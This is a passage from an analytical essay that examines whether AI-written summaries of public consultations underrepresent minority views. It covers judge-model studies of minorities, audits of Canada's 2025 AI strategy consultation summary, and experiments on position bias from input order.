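The plateau is also weak evidence about rare views. Suppose 1% of the public holds some view. A random sample of 10 people has about a 10% chance of including anyone who holds it, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Collecting more replies therefore matters most for rare views. But if leaving the view out of the summary lowers its holders' scores by 0.3, the average over all contributors falls by only 0.003. The margins of error on the models' overall scores are at least that large. The averages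 could therefore stay flat even if summaries of larger consultations left out more and more rare views.

### Minorities by self-report

To study minority opinions directly, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, the tariff question and the AI question. They asked each participant whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who answered "yes" counted as the minority, and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" did not. Each model summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question, and DeliberationJudge scored how well the summary represented each one.

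Every model's summaries scored lower on representing the minority. The gap in the average score was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the fact that fewer participants reported a minority opinion on tariffs, which would make those opinions easier to overlook. Two questions are too few to establish this, particularly because the tariff question is two-sided and concerns national policy, while the AI question is open-ended and asks about people's own lives.

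Self-report doesn't require anyone to define the possible positions in advance, but people can be wrong about what others think. The researchers also asked about the whole country, while the summary covers 1,000 people from an online recruitment platform. Someone who correctly believes that most Americans disagree with them could still be in the majority among those 1,000.

### Minorities by local outlier factor

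The revised study adds a second definition, based on the content of the opinions rather than on what people believe about one another. It uses the local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* (2000) to find unusual items in large databases. The measure treats each item as a point, with similar items close together. Embeddings can turn opinions into such points.

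A point is an outlier if the area around it is much emptier than the areas around its nearest neighbours. The comparison is local because the same distance can be ordinary in one place and unusual in another. For example, if opinions vary on one side of a debate and are nearly identical on the other, a moderately different opinion stands out only on the second side.

The calculation starts with a number k, which sets how many nearest neighbours to consider. For a point p and a neighbour o, it has three steps:

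reach(p, o) = the larger of (a) the distance from p to o and (b) the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour

density(p) = 1 / (the average of reach(p, o) over p's neighbours)

LOF(p) = the average of density(o) / density(p) over p's neighbours

Option (b) in the first step keeps tiny differences among points that are close together from having a large effect. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a tight cluster have values close to 1. Points in much emptier surroundings than their neighbours have higher values.

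For example, if five opinions lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line and k = 2, the nearest neighbours of the opinion at 10 are those at 3 and 2. They are at distances of 7 and 8, so its density is 1/7.5. Each of the other four opinions has an average reach of 1.5 and a density of 1/1.5. The opinion at 10 therefore has a local outlier factor of 7.5/1.5, or 5, and each of the others has a factor of 1.

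Under this definition, the minority's average representativeness score was again lower than everyone else's. The table also shows the gaps as steps on the original five-point rating scale.

| Definition of the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Up to 0.08 (0.64 of a step) | About 0.02 (0.16 of a step) |
| Local outlier factor | 0.03 (0.24 of a step) | 0.04 (0.32 of a step) |

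The gap is larger on tariffs under the first definition and on AI under the second. The groups of people who meet each definition overlap by less than 10%, which helps explain the difference.

The overlap is low partly because the local outlier factor is better at finding unusual replies than small groups that share a position. It identifies opinions with few close neighbours, and a minority opinion can have many. If three more people join the line in the example, at positions 11, 12 and 13, the opinion at 10 becomes part of a cluster like the first one. Its local outlier factor falls from 5 to 1, although it is as far from the original cluster as before. In a set of 1,000 replies, 50 people who all objected to a tariff for the same reason might not count as outliers. Embeddings can also place opposite opinions close together when their wording is similar.

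The two results are therefore evidence about two kinds of contributor, people who feel they are in the minority and people who write something unusual. It is somewhat reassuring that both results point the same way, but the second test doesn't confirm the first, because it mostly covers people outside the first group.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Every model showed a gap on self-reported minorities, but this consistency is weaker evidence than it looks because the models all summarized the same opinions and the same judge scored all of the summaries. If the judge tends to give those opinions low scores, every model will appear to neglect them.

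The revised study includes a control for chance, which uses randomly chosen groups instead of minorities. This is useful because any two groups of people will differ a little in their average scores. However, a random group contains about the same mix of clear and unclear opinions as everyone else, so the control can't detect a gap that arises because minority opinions are harder to represent.

Self-reported minority opinions are often vague, which could produce this kind of gap. For example, one participant might write that tariffs have raised the price of parts for their repair shop, while another writes only that they see things differently from most people. A summary can mention the cost of parts, but the second reply gives it little to include. A low score for that reply would reflect its lack of content rather than an omission by the model. Outliers pose a similar problem, since an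 off-topic reply is unusual and a good summary may rightly leave it out.

The judge could also have learned to give some opinions low scores regardless of the summary. Raters with unusual views probably tended to find that the summaries didn't reflect them. A model trained on their ratings could learn to associate such opinions with low scores, even when a summary covers them well. Researchers could test this by writing summaries that state the minority opinions in full and checking whether the judge scores them as highly for the minority as it scores ordinary summaries for the majority. Any remaining gap would come from the judge or the wording of the opinions.

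The judge could instead understate real differences between groups, because its scores probably vary less than human ratings do. If minority contributors would rate a summary lower for reasons that aren't apparent from what they wrote, its scores won't reflect that part of the gap.

A correlation of 0.48 means that the judge's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in human ratings. No judge could account for all of the rest, because two people with the same opinion may rate the same summary differently. Averaging over hundreds of opinions largely cancels out errors of this kind, but it doesn't cancel out errors that fall more heavily on one group, and a correlation calculated over everyone can't show whether the judge makes such errors.

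The study's rankings of the models on representativeness are even less reliable, so they are poor evidence about which model represents people best. The researchers compared the judge's ranking of five models with the human ranking and found a rank correlation of 0.60, versus 0.90 to 1.00 on the other three dimensions. Swapping the first and third models in a ranking of five gives a correlation of 0.60. Of the 120 possible orderings, 21 would match the human ranking at least that well, so a random ordering would do so 17.5% of the time. The minority gaps don't depend on this ranking, because they compare two groups of contributors to the same summary.

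The judge is also much less reliable on unfamiliar topics. The researchers tested it on two new questions, about banning mobile phones in schools and about flexible work. Its rank correlation with human ratings of representativeness was 0.20, compared with 0.47 on the original ten topics, and its correlation for informativeness was 0.05. GPT-4.1, a larger model that they trained on the same data, did worse on every dimension. The minority experiment used two of the original topics, where the judge is more reliable. An official checking a consultation on another topic would have little reason to trust the judge's scores.

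### What a gap of 0.04 means

A gap of 0.04 is about a third of a step on the five-point scale. Taken at face value, it means that minority contributors would, on average, rate a summary slightly lower on whether it reflected their perspective. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.072 on the four dimensions combined, so the gap is small in absolute terms but not small compared with the differences that people might consider when choosing a model.

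The average is compatible with very different summaries. Suppose there are 100 minority contributors, and consider three ways in which their average score could fall 0.04 below everyone else's:

| What happens to the 100 minority contributors | Total fall in scores | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| All of them give a rating about a third of a step lower | 100 × 0.04 = 4 | 0.04 |
| 32 of them give a rating one step lower | 32 × 0.125 = 4 | 0.04 |
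| 8 of them give the lowest rating instead of the highest | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 0.04 |

The first pattern could arise if the summary mentions every minority view but softens each one. The third could arise if it covers 92 people as fully as it covers the majority but omits the other eight. Those eight might include the only person who noticed a serious flaw in the policy, or they might have written nothing useful.

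A policymaker who reads the summary would want to know which of these happened and whether the missing material would have changed their decision, but they can't learn either from the average. The raters judged whether a summary reflected their own views, not whether someone who read only the summary would get an accurate idea of what people think. A summary with one clear sentence about a minority view and the fact that 6% of people hold it could inform that reader very well, even if the people who hold the view would have liked more detail.

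*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) states the finding more strongly than this evidence allows. It cites the study as demonstrating that summaries "systematically underrepresent minority perspectives", and also for an effect of input order. It raises the concern about minority views for summaries of thousands of contributions. The direction of the gaps supports that concern, but the direct evidence comes from two questions, with 1,000 opinions on each, and a judge that predicts human ratings only moderately well. A more convincing test would have the minority contributors rate the summaries of their opinions, and with 1,000 people per question it would not need an automated judge.

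## Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public what its next AI strategy should contain, then used four language models to help analyse the replies. It later published the replies and a summary, so outsiders could compare them. A law professor, a news outlet and a researcher each checked part of the summary, and they found disagreements that it blurred or dropped. But a fairer comparison did not support their most striking statistic, that the official summaries covered people's views worse than a few randomly chosen replies did.

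### How the department wrote its report

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that ran the consultation, describes it in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Over 11,300 participants gave more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions on eight topics, such as education, security and investment. About 83% took part as individuals and the rest on behalf of organizations. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports. ISED published its summary of the responses and reports on February 2, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026).

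The four models were Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. They cleaned up the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes, in what ISED calls a classification pipeline. ISED then drew on the pipeline's output to draft the report, with parts "paraphrased or taken directly", so the models also did some of the writing.

People reviewed the work at several stages and made sure that the pipeline had a success rate of at least 90% in assigning responses to categories. At 90%, about 6,500 responses could have ended up in the wrong category or in none. A high overall success rate also doesn't show that rare views were categorized correctly. A system that misfiles all 50 unusual objections in a batch of 1,000 but sorts the rest correctly is 95% accurate.

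ISED looked for minority opinions. Outside research experts suggested using the task force's reports to help refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions" among the responses. This could help find objections that also appeared in those reports, but probably not others. ISED did not list the minority opinions it found.

The report gives exact percentages for respondents' occupations, ages and provinces, but none for their opinions. Readers learn that concerns about premature deployment were "widespread" and that "many" people warned of an AI bubble, but not whether those words mean 10% of respondents or 60%.

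### Objections that faded as the text got shorter

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, argues in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the summary reduces conflicting visions to a "false consensus". This is a little unfair to the body of the report, which says people were divided between optimism about AI and skepticism about its risks. The criticism is fairer to the report's conclusion, and fairer still to ISED's web page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, which condenses the findings on each topic into a few bullet points.

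| Topic | Body of the report | Conclusion of the report | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up AI companies | "Skepticism runs deep", and many warn of a bubble | "Opinion was clear" that companies need support, with sustainable growth ahead of hype | Pursue sustainable growth over "hype-driven scaling" |
| Safe AI and public trust | Many are strongly skeptical of generative AI | "General consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance | Require transparency and oversight, address key risks and enforce compliance |
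| Education and skills | Concerns about job losses, environmental harm and dependence on AI | Teach AI literacy, with an emphasis on ethics and critical thinking | Much the same as the conclusion |

The shorter versions turn doubts about a policy into advice on how to carry it out. For example, the web page presents someone who thinks the government should not spend public money on a bubble as wanting AI companies to grow sustainably, which changes the person's request rather than just softening it.

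### Where the experts disagreed

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared the task force's 32 reports with the official summary of them. He found that the experts gave blunter advice and disagreed more than the summary suggests.

The experts disagreed about regulation. Nearly all of them thought AI adoption depends on public trust, but some wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment, put Canadian companies at a disadvantage and cover technology that Canada doesn't control. Task force member Taylor Owen's report, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Strategy Task Force Final Report*, calls effective governance "imperative". The official summary describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and "streamlined regulatory frameworks", and the word "streamlined" may be its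 only reference to the warning about broad rules.

Experts also disagreed about how to spend public money on companies. Geist notes that some thought grants had become counterproductive, because they protect companies from market discipline without bringing them customers. These experts wanted the government to support companies by buying from them. The ISED summary mentions grants as an example of useful investment, and its next sentence reports a "broad consensus" on modernizing government procurement. It does not indicate that some experts preferred procurement to grants.

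Geist relied on AI summaries too, uploading all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the main themes and areas of disagreement. A model asked for disagreements may exaggerate minor differences. Geist also doesn't give the number of experts on each side, so "some" could mean one or ten. The comparison still suggests that a summary's treatment of dissent may depend on whether anyone asks for it. ISED has not published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked for disagreements.

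The task force's 32 reports were short enough for one person to read in a few days. A reporter at the technology news outlet BetaKit read all 348 pages, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy*. The public sent 64,600 responses, which is a good reason to use AI to process them, but not to process the task force's reports.

### Counting mentions of benefits and harms

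In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit also tried to supply the missing numbers for the public's replies. Its staff listed words associated with four themes and used a short program to search all the submissions for them. Words about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of submissions and words about its harms in 34.6%. By theme, words for economic growth appeared in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

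A word count can't establish BetaKit's conclusion that Canadians are as concerned about harms as they are excited about benefits. BetaKit's list of productivity words included "efficiency", so a complaint that companies use efficiency as an excuse for layoffs would count as a mention of a benefit. The questions probably influenced the counts too, since several were about how to help AI companies grow, and people tend to repeat the words of a question in their answers. The count does show that harms were a common subject, and that the official report could easily have included rough figures.

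BetaKit asked the minister's office how the government had weighted the responses. A spokesperson did not answer the question, but pointed to the published summary and data and said the government was working to engage underrepresented groups. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that the lack of detail was no surprise because such reports are meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion. That is a reasonable defence of a short report, but such a report is of limited use to readers who want to know how many people objected.

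### Measuring coverage one submission at a time

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) tried to measure how well the official text covered each person's submission. The paper's first version, from April 2026, examined two of the eight topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust.

Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text, then removed texts that were very short, in French, duplicated or off topic. This left 2,496 submissions on education and 2,757 on trust, from 2,861 people in total. The official summary of each topic is six sentences long, with about 100 words on education and 90 on trust, which is less than one word for every 20 submissions.

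Mahajan then computed embeddings for every submission and every summary sentence, and defined the coverage of a submission as its cosine similarity to the closest sentence:

coverage of submission i = the highest cosine similarity between i and any of the six summary sentences

Mahajan counted a person as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) below the average:

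threshold = mean coverage − standard deviation of coverage

By this definition, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These figures provide almost no evidence about the quality of the summaries, because in any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of values fall more than one standard deviation below the mean. If a better summary had raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the threshold would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

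Looking at who fell below the threshold is more informative. Mahajan used a clustering algorithm to group submissions with similar embeddings, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read ten typical submissions from each group and name it. The table gives the results for five of the seven groups on trust.

| Group | Submissions | Mean coverage | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |
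| Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |

According to Mahajan, the summaries show an "unambiguous" pattern of excluding critics and covering supporters. The group that distrusts oversight does differ greatly from the rest. But half of the group on transparency and regulation also fell below the threshold, although the summary opens with the statement that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance. That group accounts for about 30% of all the low scores on this topic. Disagreement with the summary can hardly explain that group's low scores, so something else must also lower coverage.

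Length is one possible explanation, since longer submissions tended to score higher. A reply consisting only of "strict rules" may be fully consistent with the summary but have an embedding unlike that of any full sentence in it. Mahajan estimated that being among the shortest fifth of submissions lowers coverage by almost 0.04. That figure is hard to interpret because the method adjusted for word count while estimating the effect of a low word count.

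The measure can also overstate coverage. Of 304 submissions grouped as skeptical of AI in education, only 0.7% had low scores. The summary may have covered their views, since it mentions worries about dependence on AI. But embeddings can place opposite statements close together, so "schools should not teach with AI" might score well against a sentence that recommends more AI education.

Among the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the threshold on both. If low scores on the two topics were unrelated, only about 54 people would have fallen below it on both. Low coverage therefore depends partly on the person, but it is unclear from these counts whether the cause is a lasting opinion, such as distrust of AI, or a habit of writing short answers.

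### Why a different baseline changed the result

In the April version, Mahajan set a baseline for average coverage by drawing six submissions at random, treating them as the six sentences of a summary, and repeating this 2,000 times. Average coverage by the official summaries was 9.1% lower than by the random submissions on education and 8.0% lower on trust.

The comparison was unfair because a submission can answer three questions over many sentences. It is likely to resemble other submissions, which answer the same questions, more than it resembles any single sentence in a summary. The coverage formula makes this worse because it uses only the closest sentence, so it gives no credit to a summary that covers a person's three points in three separate sentences.

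A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an embedding has just three numbers, which measure how much a text discusses training, privacy and cost. A submission that discusses all three equally has the embedding (1, 1, 1).

| Text compared with the submission | Embeddings | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A summary with one sentence on each point | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1/√3, or 0.58 |
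| Another person's submission, on training and privacy only | (1, 1, 0) | 2/√6, or 0.82 |

The summary covers all three points but scores lower than the other submission, which covers only two. Real embeddings are less regular than in this example, but the same mechanism would give higher scores to whole submissions than to single sentences.

In a later version of the paper, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length, and the result reversed. The official summaries now had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The random text in the earlier comparison probably scored higher because it was longer. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that the summaries were worse than random.

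The result is still weak for a process that involved four models and several rounds of human review. But random extracts keep an advantage even at equal length, because they share the public's vocabulary and tone, unlike a department's prose. This kind of baseline is also harder to beat than it sounds, since sentences copied at random did surprisingly well in the tests of review summaries on Equal Coverage.

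In the revised version, low scores were still concentrated in certain areas, especially among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and its oversight, while several better-covered areas had few or none. The revised version also describes the problem as low coverage rather than exclusion, which is more accurate because a summary can cover a view in more general words. Mahajan had already acknowledged in April that "AI will destroy the teaching profession" might reasonably become "concerns about job displacement".

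Reading the official summaries supports this finding without any embeddings. The summary on education recommends AI education from kindergarten onwards, a literacy strategy and campaigns to demystify AI. It lists some concerns, but only as a reason for "human-centred education", and never mentions that some people object to the technology schools use. The summary on trust does report "strong skepticism toward generative AI", but ties it to a demand for strict regulation and penalties. This represents people who want tougher rules but leaves out those who doubt that anyone can hold technology companies to account, which is what the worst-covered group wrote about.

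The April version also gives some evidence that the summary softened what people wrote. GPT-4o-mini compared 20 key phrases on each topic with the submissions they came from, and rated five on education and four on trust as softened, mostly phrases about urgency, opposition or risk. The numbers are small and rely on a model's ratings, but they fit what Geist found in the summary of the expert reports.

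Another of the April findings is much weaker. Most key phrases in the summaries also appeared in the submissions (77% on education and 83% on trust), but few of the submissions' key phrases appeared in the summaries (13% on education and 18% on trust). Mahajan called this "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But each summary yielded 30 key phrases, while each set of submissions yielded more than 2,200, so even a good-faith summary of that length would leave out most of them.

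### Models, editors or the six-sentence format

The April version attributes the losses to "a structural property of neural summarization", meaning that language models tend to produce them. The audit can't establish this, because it compares the submissions only with the finished text, which both the models and the department's staff had worked on. Attard-Frost points out that ISED has not disclosed its prompts, its review procedures or how much of the text a model wrote. The report's explanation of how ISED used AI repeats its last statement almost word for word. This suggests hurried editing, but doesn't show whether the models or the staff left out the critics.

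Either the models or the editors could have caused the losses. A model that sorts responses into themes can put demands for more technology in schools and demands for less under "education", and a summary of that theme may then mention only the more common demand. Editors in a government department have reasons not to describe conflict over a policy their minister is about to announce. Geist suspects the government did not want to hear the experts' advice, but an instruction to "identify common themes" could have produced the same text even if the government did want to hear it.

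Six sentences can't do justice to 2,500 submissions, but the word limit did not force coverage to be as uneven as it was. The later version of Mahajan's study tested whether the same number of words could do better. It selected extracts from some of the submissions, then measured how well they covered other submissions not used in the selection. The extracts improved both average coverage and the coverage of the worst-covered people. Because they were chosen to improve coverage, they would not necessarily make a clearer or more useful summary.

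The summary of the expert reports is stronger evidence that the format was not to blame. ISED gave those 32 reports more than three pages, far more space per contributor than the public received, but the summary still left out the experts' disagreements over regulation and grants. It could have reported one of them in eight words: "Experts disagreed about how quickly to regulate AI."

The questionnaire probably contributed too. Most of its questions treated the growth of AI as a goal and asked how to achieve it. One asked what support would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium". People who did not share that goal had to argue with the questions instead of answering them. A report organized around the same eight topics had no obvious place for their objections, and a careful human summarizer would also have had difficulty placing them. More than 150 individuals and organizations had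 signed an open letter that asked the minister, among other things, to rewrite the survey.

ISED could separate the models' effects from the editors' by publishing the pipeline's unedited output. If the critics appear in that output, the editors removed them; otherwise, the models or their instructions are at fault. The department could do this for its newer consultation on AI transparency, which opened in July 2026, after the government released its AI strategy (ISED, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada*, 2026).

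The comparison also needs summaries written entirely by people. ISED reports that AI made its analysis months faster than traditional methods, but nobody has measured whether traditional methods would have preserved more of the dissent. Because the public replies are available, researchers could ask several people to read a sample and write 100 words on each topic, then check whether these summaries represent the critics of educational technology any better.

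## Experiments that change the order of the inputs

The Canadian audits could not show whether the models or the editors had left out the critics. Researchers can isolate one effect of a model by giving it the same documents in a different order. The views stay the same, so a faithful summary should cover each document about equally well wherever it appears in the list. If coverage depends on a document's position, the model has a position bias.

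Experimenters usually put each document in several positions and measure how much it contributes to the output each time. Because this compares each document with itself, differences in length or clarity can't explain the result. A preference for early documents is called primacy, and a preference for late ones is called recency. If a model has both, a plot of contribution against position is U-shaped, with documents in the middle contributing least.

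Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the U-shape well known in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the passage was in the middle. At worst, the model was less accurate than when it answered from memory with no passages.

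Newer models are much better at this task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 20 documents and 500 questions per language, and measured the bias as:

gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and even an unbiased model would usually show a small gap by chance. Most models still had a U-shaped curve. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

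DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering did almost equally well at every position. The researchers examined 65 questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. An aggregator must also compare or reconcile its inputs when some of them dissent.

However, a summarizer has to find what is in the documents and also divide limited space among them. A model that can find an answer anywhere in a list may still give the first document more than its share of the summary.

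### Three articles on abortion

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested the effect of input order using 120 American news articles about abortion. Ma sorted them into 40 sets of three, each with one article that supported abortion rights, one neutral article and one that opposed them. The articles in a set were of similar length, between 300 and 1,600 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized every set in all six possible orders, producing 240 summaries. The prompt asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

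Ma then compared each summary with its three articles, using three measures. The table shows η², the share of the variation in scores explained by an article's position.

| Measure | What it compares | Supporting article | Neutral article | Opposing article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Words that appear in the same order in both texts | 3.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of individual words in context | 7.2% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
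| SummaC | Whether the article entails the summary | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Only the three BERTScore effects were statistically significant. An article scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher when it was listed first than when it was listed second or third, and scores for the second and third positions did not differ significantly. This is a primacy effect with no sign of a U-shape, although a list of three has only one middle position.

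The effect is only 4% to 7% partly because the total variation includes differences between articles that have nothing to do with order. Ma attributes the effect to the model adopting the vocabulary and framing of the first article. For example, it might describe the same bill as protecting unborn children or as restricting abortion, depending on which article came first. SummaC, which comes closer to testing whether an article's claims reached the summary, showed no significant effect, but its scores were low throughout, so it may have missed a small one. The study is therefore good evidence that order affects wording, even when the prompt asks for balance, but weak evidence that the later articles lost any of their arguments. It also covers only one model and one topic.

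### Videos in different orders

Order can also affect summaries of videos, though not always in the same direction. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, gave nine models either two or four short videos and asked for a separate summary of each. They rotated the order so that every video appeared once in each position, and measured how much of a human-written description each summary covered. For two videos, their directional score is the average of:

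(coverage of second video − coverage of first video) / (coverage of first video + coverage of second video)

On short videos of household activities, GPT-5.4 scored −15% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +18%, so the two models favoured opposite positions in the input order on the same material. A score of −15% could mean, for instance, that the summaries covered 46% of the first video's description and 34% of the second's.

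These were the two largest scores out of more than 50, and each came from only 27 pairs of videos, so chance probably exaggerated them. On news videos, no model scored much more than 2% in either direction. The study suggests that position bias isn't limited to text, but it gives little basis for predicting which position a model will favour.

A directional score can also miss a bias when the advantages of the first and last positions cancel out. With four short leisure videos, InternVL3.5-14B's score was near zero, at 0.07%, even though its coverage of the two middle videos was 2.65 percentage points lower than its coverage of the two at the ends.

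### Tweets grouped by dialect

Input order affects fairness more when inputs from similar contributors are grouped together. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) used 25 sets of 90 tweets, with 30 tweets from each of three dialect groups, which the dataset labels African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Seven models wrote five-sentence summaries of each set, once with the tweets mixed and three times with them grouped by dialect.

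The researchers measured the cosine similarity between a summary and each group's tweets. Their fairness gap is the highest of the three similarities minus the lowest. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Arrangement | White-aligned | African-American | Hispanic-aligned | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned first | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| African-American first | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
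| Hispanic-aligned first | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Mixed | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

On average, the summaries were closest to whichever group of tweets came first. Standard measures of text quality hardly changed with the order, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the problem. Summaries written by people, who saw the tweets in mixed order, did not favour any part of the list.

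The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The bias was strongest in BART, LED and PRIMERA, three older models built or trained for summarizing. Claude 3 Opus, the newest of the seven, had a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 in every arrangement. Its summaries were always closest to the White-aligned tweets, even when another group came first. Mixing the tweets can't correct this, because their order doesn't cause it.

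### How grouping turns a position bias into a minority bias

The same mechanism can work against a minority view, although the three dialect groups were equal in size and dialect is not an opinion. In an invented example, 100 people reply to a proposal to close a street to cars, 80 in favour and 20 against. The summarizing model weights each of the first 20 replies three times as heavily as each later one, regardless of which side the reply takes. The total weight is 20 × 3 + 80 × 1 = 140.

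| Where the 20 opponents stand | Opponents among the first 20 replies | Opponents' weight | Opponents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed with the supporters | 4 | 4 × 3 + 16 × 1 = 28 | 20% |
| All at the end | 0 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 14% |
| All at the start | 20 | 20 × 3 = 60 | 43% |

When the opponents' replies are evenly mixed with the others, they get exactly their share of the summary, although the model is as biased as before. When their replies all come last, they lose almost a third of that share. When their replies all come first, the opponents get more than two fifths of the weight despite being only a fifth of the contributors, which could make the proposal look much more controversial than it is.

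Grouping like this can easily happen by accident. A spreadsheet may be sorted by answer. Or a residents' group may hear about the proposal late and send all its objections in the final week, so they end up last when an official pastes the replies into a prompt in order of arrival.

### No clear effect among 1,000 comments

An earlier abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reported order bias, but the February 2026 version found no meaningful sensitivity to order. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized the first 500 comments, and then all 1,000, on tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives. DeliberationJudge, the study's trained judge, scored how well the summaries represented each comment. The researchers plotted average scores for groups of 20 comments in list order and saw no consistent rise or fall.

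This is a weaker test than the others because the researchers don't describe changing the order of the comments. They also looked for a trend in one direction, which a U-shaped curve would not produce.

A more basic problem is that the judge estimates whether a summary reflects a person's view, not whether the model used that person's comment. Suppose a model ignored everything after the first 100 comments in a well-mixed list of 1,000. Those 100 would contain the common views in roughly the same proportions as the rest, so the summary would reflect the view of a person in 900th place about as often as that of a person in 50th place, and the curve would be flat.

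Rare views would be represented less well, but too few people hold them to change the curve much. The result is therefore reassuring about common views in a mixed list, but it provides little evidence about rare views or about lists in which one side's inputs are grouped together.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why some found an effect and this one did not.

| Study | Inputs | Arrangement | Effect of order |
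|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | 3 articles | One per stance, in all six orders | Wording closer to the first article |
| Xu and colleagues | 2 or 4 videos | Rotated | Direction varied by model and subject |
| Olabisi and Agrawal | 90 tweets | Blocks of 30 by dialect | First block favoured on average |
| Olabisi and Agrawal | 90 tweets | Mixed | Little difference between groups |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | 500 or 1,000 comments | No grouping by stance described | No consistent trend |

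The number of inputs alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because a longer list gives a model more to overlook. Grouping is the best-supported explanation, because the tweet experiment changed only the arrangement, and mixing the tweets shrank the gap. Repetition probably matters too. Among 1,000 comments, one near the top is likely to express the same view as one near the bottom, but in a set of three articles, no other article can substitute for the last one. The experiments also used different measures, and BERTScore can detect a change in vocabulary even when everyone's view is still represented.

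A direct test would have the same models summarize the same 1,000 comments twice, once in random order and once sorted by stance. The tariff comments already have stance labels, so this would take little extra work.

### Shuffling, repeating and merging

Shuffling the inputs takes almost no effort and prevents accidental grouping. It reduced the average fairness gap for tweets to 0.04, from between 0.09 and 0.14. But it protects groups better than individuals. In the street example, a shuffled group of 20 opponents will usually have about four members near the top. A lone opponent has a one-in-five chance of a good position and otherwise still gets only a third of the weight.

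Running a model several times with the inputs in different orders can reduce errors due to position, because these errors differ from run to run and tend to cancel out. *Found in the Middle* (2023) describes a method for ranking tasks in which a model ranks the same list several times, shuffled at random each time. The method then finds the ranking closest to all the results, measuring the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they put in opposite order.

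Summaries have no such simple average. Somebody, usually another model, has to merge them, and the rule for merging can matter more than the shuffling. Suppose a lone objection has a 60% chance of appearing in a summary if it stands in the first fifth of the list and a 20% chance otherwise. In a random order, its overall chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. With five independent runs, the results are:

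| Rule for merging five summaries | Chance that the objection survives |
|---|---|
| Keep every point that appears in at least one summary | 81% |
| Keep only points that appear in at least three | 14% |

The second rule halves the objection's chance of being included compared with a single run, even though the five runs together treat every position equally. The first rule preserves dissent much better, but it also keeps any error that appears in just one summary and produces a longer result. A model told only to combine five summaries may lean towards the second rule, given that the synthesis model in the council experiment by Wu and colleagues often dropped points found in only one answer.

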